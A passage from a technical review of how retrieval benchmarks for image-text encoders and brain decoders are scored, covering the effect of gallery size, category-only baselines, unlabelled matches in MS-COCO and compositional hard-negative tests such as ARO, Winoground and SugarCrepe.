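Accuracy fell by more than two thirds even though the embeddings stayed the same. If the first and last rows appeared in separate papers, they would seem to describe different systems. The neighbour overlap that Koepke and colleagues measured also fell in larger galleries, so it should be interpreted with the same care.

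Dividing accuracy by chance does not solve the problem, because the multiple nearly tripled over the same range. Chance falls in proportion to 1/N, while the accuracy of any reasonably good system falls more slowly. The multiple also cannot exceed N, so a perfect score among 100 candidates is only 100 times chance. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* describes a system that identified 116 of 120 photographs from one person's brain scans, which is 116 times chance. BLUR's 5.80% among 2,000 gives the same multiple. A multiple well above 1 shows that the embeddings share some information, and Wang and colleagues used it this way in their test of a generative model on social-media videos. However, the multiple does not show how that model compares with one tested on a different gallery.

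Converting accuracy to bits with Fano's inequality doesn't help either, because the result still depends on the number of candidates. For the same embeddings, BLUR's accuracy implies at least 0.8 bits with 200 candidates and at least 0.3 bits with 2,000. Both statements are true because they are lower bounds.

The Gaussian model fits BLUR's results much better. A d′ of about 1.8 reproduces BLUR's accuracy at all four gallery sizes and corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 90%. For this system, d′ would be a fair way to compare results across gallery sizes. The Telugu results are a reason to check the fit at several sizes before relying on it.

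### Scores close to 100%

A score close to 100% leaves little room to tell good systems from better ones. In the test with 120 photographs, the system made four errors for the first person. A better system could gain at most 3.3 percentage points, about two standard errors of the score.

Such a score can hide a large difference between systems. Suppose one system has U = 0.9999 for every query and another has U = 0.999999. With 120 candidates, they would score 98.8% and 99.99%. On 120 queries, the first would make one or two errors on average and none about a quarter of the time, so the two could easily tie. With 100,000 candidates, the first would score almost zero and the second about 90%. Telling them apart requires a larger or harder gallery.

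### Predicting accuracy on a larger gallery

Testing on large galleries takes a lot of resources, so researchers have tried to predict accuracy on them from smaller tests. The earliest method compared here came from brain decoding. In 2008, Kendrick Kay and colleagues used brain scans to identify which of 1,750 photographs a person had seen, with an accuracy above 75%. They extrapolated that accuracy would fall below 10% only when the gallery reached about 10^9.5 photographs, or three billion.

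The method described in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) smooths the scores of each query's wrong candidates into a continuous curve. It estimates U for that query as the area under the curve to the left of the match's score, raises the estimate to the power N − 1, and averages the results over all queries.

The result depends heavily on how much smoothing the researcher applies. Without any, each query that succeeded in the small test would have an estimated win rate of exactly 1 and would be predicted to succeed in a gallery of any size. Raising the estimated win rate to the power of the number of distractors also turns random error into bias. Suppose a query's true win rate is 0.99 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1.00, so it is right on average. With 100 candidates, the true chance of success is 37%,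 but the estimated chance averages 57%. Slavutsky and Benjamini add that taking the logarithm of every score changes the prediction, even though it leaves every ranking unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues avoid the power by working with accuracies. A test with K candidates also gives the accuracy for every smaller gallery, and these are unbiased estimates of the average of U, U², U³ and so on. They write D(u) for the share of queries with a win rate of at most u, and show that

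$$A_N=1-(N-1)\int_0^1 D(u)\,u^{N-2}\,du$$

They then model D as a weighted sum of fixed smooth curves, choose the weights that best reproduce the accuracies up to K, and use the formula for larger N.

In simulations, the typical error in the worst case was 0.9 percentage points when they went from 5,000 candidates to 10,000, and 5.4 points when they went to 100,000. Starting from only 500 candidates and going to 10,000, it was 9.8 points. On photographs of 1,672 people, the older method was more accurate. Predicting from 400 people, it had a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the new one. On the 400 Telugu characters, the results were mixed:

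| Classifier | True accuracy, 400 characters | Regression, from 20 | Density estimate, from 20 | Regression, from 100 | Density estimate, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 98.6% | 96.1% | 49.0% | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 88.2% | 74.7% | 72.1% | 70.9% |
| Support vector machine | 54.5% | 67.3% | 51.6% | 59.7% | 43.7% |

Here "regression" is Zheng and colleagues' method, and "density estimate" is Kay's, using one of the two ways they tried of choosing the smoothing. None of these three classifiers scores each character separately, so the theory does not strictly cover them. Even so, fourfold extrapolations were usually accurate to within a few points, but twentyfold ones could be badly wrong.

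Slavutsky and Benjamini proved that the two methods estimate the same quantity, one from the scores and the other from the accuracies. Their own method, CleaneX, uses both. A small neural network takes the scores of a query's match and all its distractors and outputs an estimate of U. Training adjusts the network until the estimates, raised to the appropriate powers and averaged, reproduce the accuracies at every gallery size up to K. Raising the same estimates to a higher power and averaging them then gives the predicted accuracy for a larger gallery.

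Slavutsky and Benjamini tested CleaneX by extrapolating from 10 classes to 100 on pictures of everyday objects, from 200 people to 1,672 on the same set of faces, and from 200 photographs to 1,000 on Kay's brain scans. Its error was 18%, 32% and 22% lower than the regression's, respectively. It was also 7% lower than the density estimate's on the objects and 73% lower on the brain scans, but the density estimate did better on the faces. Any peculiarity of the small gallery also carries over into all three methods' predictions, which they found to be a considerable source of error.

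A fixed gallery cannot identify the queries that matter most at a large scale. If a match loses to one distractor in a million, a sample of 50,000 will probably contain no distractor that beats it. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that search up to 100 million photographs for a particular object. The paper writes the formula in terms of hardness, x = 1 − U, so that a match ranks first among N distractors with probability (1 − x)^N. For queries whose match beats nearly every distractor, it fits a curve to the roughly 200 highest distractor scores and extends the curve to the match's score. Hydrologists use the same statistical theory to estimate the size of floods that have not yet occurred.

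The estimates of mean average precision from a random 5% of the distractors were within 0.008 of the true result at 100 million for five image encoders. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when all of a query's correct images are near the top. The score on the 5% sample itself was 0.08 to 0.13 too high, and assuming that failures absent from the sample never occur gave estimates 0.04 to 0.07 too high. Top-one accuracy would probably be harder to predict, because the power (1 − x)^N magnifies errors in x, while mean average precision is less sensitive to them.

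Their data also show how win rates are distributed in practice. With the encoder DINOv3, the match still ranked first among 100 million distractors for 55% of queries, which resembles system B. The hardness of the other queries ranged over about six orders of magnitude. A model that gave every query the same hardness, as in system A, predicted a score of zero.

A match with hardness x will usually rank first in galleries much smaller than 1/x and almost certainly won't in galleries much larger. If hardness is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the gallery causes about the same share of queries to fail, so accuracy falls linearly with the logarithm of N. Face recognition shows the same pattern. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a study in which top-one accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm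 of gallery size as the gallery grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people.

### When the distractors are not independent draws

All of these predictions assume that the extra distractors come from the same population as the first ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that nothing can be predicted without this assumption, since the first candidates might all be easy to tell apart and the new ones nearly identical. The assumption often fails in ways that are easy to miss. For example, Meivar and Avidan warn against using the first files in a collection as a sample, because collections are often sorted by date or source, so neighbouring files resemble each other.

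Near-duplicates make a gallery easier than its size suggests. Suppose the distractors are 10 photographs, each with 10 copies. A match that beats one copy almost certainly beats the other nine, so it faces about 10 independent tests instead of 100. With U = 0.95, its chance of ranking first is about 60%, compared with 0.6% for 100 independent distractors. The average rank of the match is the same in both cases. In Meivar and Avidan's pool of 100 million photographs, such clustering changed the results by a few percent at most.

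The queries in a test usually all face the same gallery. The formula still gives the right average over many galleries, but a single gallery can be unusually hard or easy for all the queries. In *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*, a system identified 33% of a particular set of 45 photographs from brain scans, but about 38% when the 45 were drawn at random from a larger set.

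The formula also fails if the scoring rule uses information from other queries. Xiao and colleagues tested one such rule, Hungarian matching, which assigns all the queries at once and gives each photograph to at most one query. With 200 queries and 200 photographs, it doubled BLUR's accuracy from 20.05% to 40.15%, because every photograph belonged to exactly one query and each assignment ruled out an option for the rest. With 2,000 photographs, most of which belonged to no query, it raised accuracy only from 5.80% to 6.70%. The large gain depended on every photograph matching a query, which would not be the case in a real search engine.

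### Reporting a curve

Testers can avoid most of these problems by reporting accuracy as a curve over gallery size. This needs no extra computation by the encoders. If a match beats R of the K − 1 distractors in the full gallery, the share of smaller galleries of size N in which it ranks first is

$$\binom{R}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{K-1}{N-1}$$

Zheng and colleagues showed that averaging this over queries gives the exact mean accuracy over every possible smaller gallery. In the four-item example from the first section, the correct caption for the photograph of the dog on the beach scored higher than two of its three distractors, and the correct captions for the other three photographs scored higher than all of theirs. Image-to-text accuracy is therefore 92% with two candidates, 83% with three and 75% with four.

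A curve of accuracy against the number of candidates shows when the ranking of two systems reverses. On the Telugu characters, the nearest-neighbour classifier was ahead of logistic regression with 20 candidates (96.4% against 92.2%) but well behind with 400 (59.1% against 71.1%). Results at only one of these sizes would have suggested that one classifier was clearly better. The curve also allows comparison with any paper that used a smaller gallery from the same source.

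The curve should run from two candidates to the full gallery on a logarithmic scale, with chance marked and error bars that reflect the number of queries. Any part beyond the full gallery is a prediction and should look different. The report should also state where the distractors came from and whether the tester removed duplicates, because two curves are comparable only if their galleries are samples of the same population.

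## How the choice of distractors changes what the score shows

A retrieval test measures only the distinctions an encoder needs to rule out the distractors. In the four-item example, the setting matters only because of the caption "dog on grass". If the only distractors were "red bus" and "bowl of soup", an encoder that recognised dogs but could not tell sand from grass would still match the beach photograph to its caption every time. Adding a hundred captions about ships, cakes and bicycles would make the gallery much larger without testing whether the encoder can recognise a beach.

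### The category-only decoder

We can find how high a score can go without this finer information by imagining a category-only decoder, which recovers an item's category perfectly and nothing else about it. Given a photograph of a dog, it rules out every caption about something else and guesses among the dog captions. If this decoder could match a reported score, the score is not evidence of anything finer than category.

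Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, worked out the two-way accuracy of such systems on a large test set with k categories of equal size. The single distractor shares the match's category with probability 1/k, and the decoder then guesses right half the time. Otherwise it picks the match with some probability q, so that

$$A_2=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

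A category-only decoder has q = 1, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% for two categories, 90% for five and 95% for ten. Any feature that divides the items into groups can serve as the category. For example, Lazaridou and colleagues' networks could win about 90% of games by communicating one of five colours.

In a small test set, the distractor is less likely to share the match's category, because an item cannot be its own distractor. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) give the correction for this in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity. With 12 pictures in two equal categories, only 5 of the 11 possible distractors share the match's category, so a decoder that identifies only the category scores 77.3% instead of the 75% expected in a large set.

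The formula for larger galleries follows from the average of $U^{N-1}$, where U is a query's win rate. A decoder that breaks ties at random gives each match a win rate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 − 1/k and 1. Averaging over that range gives

$$A_N=k\int_{1-1/k}^{1}u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{k}{N}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{N}\right]$$

The expected number of different categories in the gallery is $k[1-(1-1/k)^N]$, and the decoder's expected accuracy is that number divided by N. Its accuracy as a multiple of chance is therefore the expected number of categories present, which levels off at k as the gallery grows. The formula is the same for meaningful categories and arbitrary tags, so random 7-bit tags (k = 128) would achieve about 70% accuracy at N = 100.

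The decoder is less accurate when the categories differ in size. Its two-way accuracy would be 98.8% with 40 equal categories, but 87% if one category held half the items and the other 39 shared the rest equally.

### One decoder, three galleries

The table gives the accuracy of a category-only decoder with 40 equal-sized categories when the tester draws the distractors at random, takes one candidate from each category, or takes every distractor from the match's own category.

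| Gallery size | Chance | Random | One per category | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98.8% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 100% | 10% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 64% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | – | 1% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 13% | – | 0.33% |

The one-per-category column stops at 40 because there are only 40 categories. With a thousand categories, the decoder would score 100% in a gallery of a thousand. Sorting items into a thousand categories takes about 10 bits of information, which is an achievement, but the perfect score would not show that the decoder could tell apart any two items in the same category.

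With random distractors, the decoder still picks the correct item from 300 candidates 13% of the time, about 40 times chance. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the decoder identifies individual items. But Shirakawa and colleagues found roughly 40 semantic clusters in a widely used brain-imaging dataset, and with that many clusters, a decoder that identified only an item's cluster could reach the same score.

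Random galleries can still rule out coarse explanations if they are large enough. On the 1,000 test images of Flickr30k, CLIP ranked the correct image first for 68.7% of captions. A decoder that knew only an image's category would need about 1,250 equal categories to match that score, which is more than the number of images in the gallery. Weng and colleagues' re-pairing experiment supports the same conclusion. Most of the replacement captions came from an image that shared an object category with the original, so a category-only decoder would have matched the replacements about as well as the original captions. The models rarely ranked the replacements first, and the experiment's design explains only part of that result.

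### Measuring category and item information separately

A tester can separate the two kinds of information by reporting two accuracies: one with distractors from other categories (between-category accuracy, B) and one with distractors from the match's own category (within-category accuracy, W). For two candidates and k equal categories, the overall accuracy combines them as

$$A_2=\frac{1}{k}\,W+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)B$$

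Suppose a test has ten equally common categories and compares each correct item with one random distractor. A decoder that identifies only the category always beats distractors from other categories (B = 100%) but performs at chance against distractors from the same category (W = 50%), so its overall accuracy is 95%. A system that beats any distractor 95% of the time, whatever its category, has the same overall accuracy. Only the second system can tell two dogs apart, and this difference shows up in W but not in overall accuracy. Information about individual items also adds little to overall accuracy. Raising W from 50% to 100% adds 5 points with ten categories and 1.25 points with forty.

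In galleries of more than two items, the tester can draw all N − 1 distractors from the match's category and compare the result with 1/N. This separate score can reveal differences that general measures miss. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) tests decoders trained partly on model-generated brain scans. Two versions scored above 96% on both general measures for 734 photographs without animals, and were within a percentage point of each other on each measure. On identification within a concept, they scored 58% and 38%.

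The relevant category may also be unrelated to what the pictures show. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) trained one decoder on brain scans from eight experiments and searched for each picture among the test pictures of seven of them. Chance top-ten accuracy was 0.08%, which implies about 12,500 candidates. They point out that a decoder that recognised only which experiment a scan came from could rule out most of these candidates. If an experiment supplied 100 of the pictures, recognising it would raise top-ten accuracy from 0.08% to 10%. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore also tested each scan against only the pictures from its own experiment.

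A model can also fail at retrieval while its embeddings still contain the category. *SPARC* (2026) studies this by hiding everything around a labelled object in a picture. It notes that even if the category cue survives, the other details needed to identify a particular picture may not. A classifier that detects "dog" from an embedding therefore cannot replace a within-category test, and neither can a high score among random distractors.

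Within-category accuracy depends on how the tester draws the categories. If all the distractors are dogs, an encoder can succeed by recognising breeds, and if they are all spaniels, it might succeed by recognising the background, such as a beach. The categories should therefore be as fine as the distinctions the encoder is claimed to make. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of alternatives, the rule for choosing distractors and the share of distractors from the same category as the match. They checked ten studies of mental imagery and found that none reported all three, although most of the studies predate the recommendation.

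### Correct answers that count as wrong

When distractors are similar to the target, some of them may also be right answers. One MS-COCO caption reads "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet". It fits many of the dataset's photographs of tennis players but is paired with only one, so an encoder that ranks another matching photograph first gets no credit.

*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. The MS-COCO test set has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, which makes 125 million possible pairs, too many for people to check. The researchers used 1,261 images and 1,333 captions as queries and had five retrieval models, including CLIP, pick the five best candidates for each. After removing duplicates, they had 46,424 pairs. Crowd workers judged 43,200 pairs on a four-point scale from "100% YES" to "100% NO". Each batch included one known match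 and one known mismatch to check that the workers were paying attention.

The workers judged 21,995 of the 43,200 pairs, about half, to be full or partial matches. That share applies only to pairs that models had already ranked near the top. After cleaning the data and adding matches from an earlier relabelling project, the researchers counted an average of 8.5 matching images per caption, where MS-COCO lists one, and 17.9 matching captions per image, where it lists five. About 97% of the original labels were correct, but they included only 21.1% of the captions that the workers accepted for an image and 13.8% of the images that the workers accepted for a caption.

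The same problem affects searches that combine a picture with a written change to it, such as a photograph of a dress and the words "is solid black, is long". *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) shows examples where FashionIQ, a standard test of such searches, counts correct results in the top ten as wrong.

### How corrected labels changed model rankings

Chun and colleagues rescored 25 models with the new labels. They also argued for replacing Recall@1, which ignores everything below the first result, with mAP@R. This measure looks at the first R results, where R is the number of correct answers for the query. At each position that holds a correct answer, it calculates the share of results so far that are correct, then adds up these shares and divides by R. If a query has eight correct answers and only the first result is right, Recall@1 is 100% and mAP@R is 12.5%. If only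 the first result is wrong, Recall@1 is 0% and mAP@R is 66%. In 3,200 comparisons, people strongly preferred the list with one wrong result at the top.

The table shows four of the models, with scores averaged over both directions.

| Model | Recall@1, original labels | Recall@1, new labels | mAP@R, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 86.1% | 91.0% | 40.5% |
| VSRN | 69.5% | 81.5% | 42.3% |
| CLIP, largest version | 64.8% | 72.2% | 28.0% |
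| PCME | 61.7% | 74.8% | 37.1% |

VSRN and PCME are smaller models that learned to match images and captions from MS-COCO alone. On the original measure, BLIP scores 17 points higher than VSRN, and CLIP scores 3 points higher than PCME. On mAP@R, VSRN scores higher than BLIP, and PCME scores higher than CLIP.

Across all 25 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between Recall@1 on the original labels and mAP@R on the new ones was 0.47, so about a quarter of all pairs of models changed order. Much of the change came from switching measures, since the correlation was 0.72 when Recall@1 was used with both sets of labels, and about one pair in seven changed order. The earlier relabelling project had increased the number of matches by only about 40%, and Recall@1 on its labels ranked the models exactly as it did on the original labels for the same gallery.

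The new labels may favour some models over others, because a match is still unlabelled if none of the five models ranked it in its top five. A model that finds different matches from those five therefore gets too little credit. Chun and colleagues found that the choice of models could change the rankings, and they used five different ones to reduce the effect. VSRN and a version of PCME were among the five, so their gains should count for somewhat less. But being among the five did not guarantee a high score, since the smallest version of CLIP was also included and its mAP@R was only 26.8%.

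Some results hold up under corrected labels. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) used both sets of additional matches to rescore a method for improving retrieval, and the method's main gain over its baseline persisted. Some smaller differences were not significant with the new labels, because the labels covered only 643 caption queries in the part of MS-COCO that the paper used.

### Captions that fit many images

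Many unlabelled matches exist because captions are short. "A person walking a dog" leaves out the breed, the place and the person's clothes, so it fits any photograph of someone walking a dog. *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on MS-COCO and Flickr30k, and on versions of both with slightly more detailed captions. The new MS-COCO captions were only about one word longer on average but had 38% more adjectives.

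Recall@1 rose by an average of 16.2% of its previous value for finding images and 6.4% for finding captions. CLIP's score for finding the right Flickr30k image went from 19.3% to 24.9%. The models and photographs were the same, so the shorter captions had not tested all of the models' ability to distinguish the images. Recall@1 did not change in two of the sixteen comparisons. In one of them, GroupViT's search for MS-COCO captions, Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 were all identical to two decimal places. This would be surprising if the captions really differed, and may be an error in the reported results.

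Caption length can also affect scores within a single dataset. *Whispers from the Neighbors* reports that the standard Flickr30k file lists each image's five captions from longest to shortest, with an average of 18.1 words for the first and 7.9 for the last. Using only the first caption of each image therefore makes the test easier than using only the last.

The text in medical datasets is often even less distinctive. In *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on 16,464 pairs of ultrasound images and texts. More than 78% of the texts came from expert reports or annotations, and the researchers generated the rest from labels and patient data. Their simplest template produces captions such as "An ultrasound image of breast with benign findings." This caption fits every benign breast scan in the gallery, so even a perfect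 encoder could only pick among them at random. The researchers acknowledge that their images and reports do not always match one to one, and that Recall@K may therefore underestimate how well their models retrieve. They suggest building a smaller test set of verified pairs.

### Why larger galleries contain more unlabelled matches

*Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (Chun and Russakovsky, 2025) argues that better annotation cannot remove the problem. Photographs record far more detail than captions mention, many photographs show the same kind of scene, and what counts as a match depends on the task. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the dataset's size, so annotators can check a smaller share of them as the dataset grows.

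Suppose a random photograph fits a caption with probability f. A gallery of N photographs then contains about f(N − 1) unlabelled matches, but only one labelled match. An average of 8.5 matching images among 5,000 implies that f is about 0.15%. At that rate, a caption would have an average of 0.15 unlabelled matches in a gallery of 100, 1.5 in a gallery of 1,000 and 1,500 in a gallery of a million.

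If all these matches fitted the caption equally well, an encoder that understood everything would have to guess among them. Its expected accuracy would be

$$A_N=\frac{1-(1-f)^N}{Nf}$$

This is the formula for the category-only decoder with f in place of 1/k. An accuracy of 13% among 300 candidates could therefore come from a decoder that identifies only which of 40 categories a picture belongs to, or equally from a perfect encoder tested on captions that each fit one picture in 40. The score is the same in both cases, but a person can tell them apart by checking whether the pictures each system ranked first fit the captions.

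Real models do better than this formula predicts. With f at 0.15%, it gives 13% for a gallery of 5,000 images, but BLIP's Recall@1 on the full MS-COCO test was 73%, averaged over both directions. One reason is that the matches are not equally good. Annotators write each caption while looking at one photograph, so the caption often fits that photograph best, and Chun and colleagues also counted partial matches. Some captions also have far fewer than 8.5 matches. The formula may still be close to the truth for captions written from a template.

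Unlabelled matches also affect what encoders learn. If a training batch contains K pairs whose images and captions are interchangeable, all K² pairings among them are correct, but the contrastive loss treats K² − K of them as mismatches. An encoder can bring the loss close to zero only by finding some difference between items that mean the same thing, which encourages it to use shortcuts. Chun and Russakovsky cite an experiment in which a method that assumes one match per item scored 40.0% on mAP@R with a smaller network and 20.2% with a larger one, while a method that allows several matches scored 40.1% and 42.1%.

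It is difficult to choose distractors that are similar to the match. Distractors from the same category prevent a decoder that only identifies the category from scoring well, but they are also more likely to be correct answers themselves. In Chun and colleagues' data, a random image fits a caption about 0.15% of the time, while about half of the pairs that the models ranked in their top five were matches. When the distractors are similar to the match, a low score can therefore mean either that the encoders did not capture the fine detail or that the captions did not contain it.

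Category labels can't settle which neighbours are correct, because two photographs can both contain a person, a dog and a frisbee while showing different events. Chun and colleagues tried counting an image and a caption as a match whenever the image contained exactly the same MS-COCO object classes as the photograph the caption was written for. The workers judged that only 65.3% of the captions matched to an image this way were correct, and only 56.6% of the images matched to a caption.

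Testers can instead have people check the nearest distractors and remove those that fit the query, or change a correct caption to make distractors that are certain to be wrong. They can also give each query a full set of right answers. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026), a test that uses written descriptions to search chest X-rays, counts every image that meets all the conditions in the query as correct. It reports precision@k, the share of the top k results that are correct, and Recall@k, which in this test requires only one correct image among the top k. When hundreds of X-rays meet the conditions, finding one is easy, so precision is the more demanding measure.

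## Whether hard negatives test meaning

If a retrieval test required a model to understand captions, scrambling them would sharply lower its score. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tried this on the MS-COCO and Flickr30k test sets in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. They shuffled the words of every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" became "eating the grass horse the", and repeated the retrieval test with four image-text models. The table gives Recall@1 for finding a caption from an image.

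| Model | MS-COCO, intact | MS-COCO, shuffled | Flickr30k, intact | Flickr30k, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 81.4% | 69.0% | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| X-VLM | 79.1% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 86.9% |
| CLIP (a small version) | 50.3% | 34.1% | 78.4% | 58.7% |
| FLAVA | 45.4% | 33.8% | 70.7% | 50.4% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, which is fair for BLIP on Flickr30k, but CLIP lost a third of its score on MS-COCO. Part of the loss probably occurred because the encoders had rarely seen scrambled text in training. A milder shuffle moved only the nouns and adjectives, which turned "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". CLIP still scored 42.0% on MS-COCO, although many of the captions now described a different scene.

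Success with scrambled captions mainly shows that the gallery seldom requires word order. A person could also pick out the right photograph for "eating the grass horse the", so this success does not show that a model is unable to use word order.

A randomly drawn gallery rarely contains two captions that use the same words to describe different scenes. As a rough calculation, suppose a caption has five content words, each of which occurs in one caption in ten. If words occurred independently, all five would appear together in one caption in 100,000, and a gallery of 5,000 captions would contain another such caption about one time in twenty. Real words cluster, so the true figure is higher, but captions with the same words also tend to describe the same arrangement. Almost all captions about a man, a horse and riding, for example, have the man riding the horse. Random batches in contrastive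 training also rarely contain captions that differ only in arrangement, so a text encoder that ignores word order can reach nearly the same loss as one that uses it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP-style models learn so little about order.

Video retrieval gives similar results. Madasu and Lal (2023), in *ICSVR*, tested 12 models on altered captions. On MSR-VTT, which has 1,000 test videos, shuffling the words lowered Recall@1 by an average of 6.3%. CLIP4Clip, which adapts CLIP to video, found the right video for 43.4% of intact captions, 37.0% of captions without their verbs, and 9.7% of captions without their nouns, adjectives and adverbs. Adding "not" to every verb, as in "a guy not wearing a red shirt not drives a car", left the scores about the same. The models still chose the video that the caption now contradicted, probably because few of the other 999 videos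 showed a man, a red shirt and a car.

### Distractors that differ in one respect

As a remedy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose adding hard negatives, which are wrong candidates chosen or written to closely resemble the right one. A hard negative caption repeats the true caption with one change, such as to its word order, a relation, an attribute or a negation. A test with one such distractor can be harder than a test with thousands of random captions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) points out that swapping attributes between objects keeps the words of a caption the same and changes only which attribute goes with which object. An encoder that registers only the set of words can do no better than chance on such a pair.

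Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. Two of its tests use Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. The relation test has 23,937 cases, each a photograph with two captions to choose from, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". They left out symmetric relations like "next to", because the swapped caption would also be true. The attribution test has 28,748 cases, in which the false caption swaps the attributes of two objects, for example by calling the door crouched and the cat open when the photograph shows a crouching cat near an open door. Each case in the two order tests has a true MS-COCO or Flickr30k caption and four scrambled versions of it, so chance accuracy is 20%.

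| Model | Relation | Attribution | MS-COCO order | Flickr30k order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 62% | 46% | 59% |
| BLIP | 59% | 88% | 32% | 37% |
| X-VLM | 73% | 87% | 36% | 47% |
| FLAVA | 24% | 73% | 4% | 13% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

BLIP, the best of the four at ordinary retrieval, gave the caption about grass eating a horse a probability of 81%. The relation scores also overstate the models' accuracy across all cases, because they average 48 relations with equal weight. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up about two thirds of the cases, and all four models scored between 49% and 52% on them. When each case counts equally, CLIP's relation score is close to 50%.

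*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a smaller, handmade test with 400 examples. Each example has two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for both photographs, and the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions. With random similarities, it earns each score a quarter of the time. The group score requires both, which means that the two true pairs must have the two highest of the four similarities. This happens by chance one time in six.

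Thrush and colleagues tested 12 models, including CLIP, and found that they often scored near or below chance, while crowd workers scored high. On the lightbulb example, only one model matched everything correctly, by a margin of 0.00013. Some failures may have causes other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of Winoground examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. The 400 examples are also too few to break the scores down much by type.

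These scores come from 2022 models and do not describe the multimodal assistants of 2026, most of which process an image and a question in one network. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* notes that text-generating models are not straightforward to score on Winoground. The scores are relevant to encoders that compare two separately computed vectors, and studies from 2026 still find the weakness in those encoders.

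### Answering without the image

A hard negative tests whether a model understands the image only if the captions alone do not reveal the answer. For example, a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image, because the statement is implausible. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the answer can be guessed from the captions alone, using two text-only models. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates grammar. Each model's answer was the caption it rated higher.

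On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList, a text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models tested. Vera, one of the text-only models, scored 82.6% on ARO's attribution test, where the best CLIP model scored 63.4%. On the MS-COCO order test, a text-only grammar model scored 74.3% and the best CLIP model 44.9%. Some of the false captions are ungrammatical, such as "Books the looking at people are", so a model can reject them without seeing the image.

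The CLIP models scored well below the text models, so they cannot have been making much use of these text cues. The tests were still unreliable, because a later model could raise its score by learning to reject odd sentences.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove the cues. They started from MS-COCO captions and had ChatGPT write false versions that were fluent and made sense. Each version replaces an object, attribute or relation, swaps two objects or two attributes, or adds something. For example, "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" became "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". People checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were true, since changing "child" to "girl" may leave a caption correct.

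In the last step, Hsieh and colleagues balanced the data. For every case, they computed how much higher the true caption scored than the false one, once with Vera and once with the grammar model, and used the two differences to place the case on a square grid. They then compared each cell with the one directly opposite, where both differences have the reverse sign, and discarded cases from the fuller cell until the numbers were equal. This made the true caption as likely to score lower than the false one as higher, and both text models' accuracy fell to about 50% on the remaining 7,512 cases.

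Among the 17 CLIP models, the best score was 96.9% when the false caption named a different object, and people scored 100%. When the false caption swapped objects, the best score was 67.5%, against 99% for people. When it swapped attributes, the best score was 74.9%, against 100% for people.

### Training on hard negatives

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used hard negatives for training. They fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO and gave each caption a false partner, made by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives or phrases. Each batch also included images similar to those already in it. They called the result NegCLIP. With $u_i$ for an image embedding, $v_i$ for its caption and $\tilde v_i$ for the false caption, the image-to-text half of the loss, as *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) writes it out, becomes

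$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(u_i,\tilde v_j)/\tau}}$$

Each image is now compared with 2B captions instead of B. The caption-to-image half of the loss is unchanged, because a false caption has no matching image.

| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
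| ARO relation | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO attribution | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| MS-COCO order | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Flickr30k order | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| MS-COCO Recall@1, image to caption | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| Flickr30k Recall@1, image to caption | 78% | 83% | 79% |

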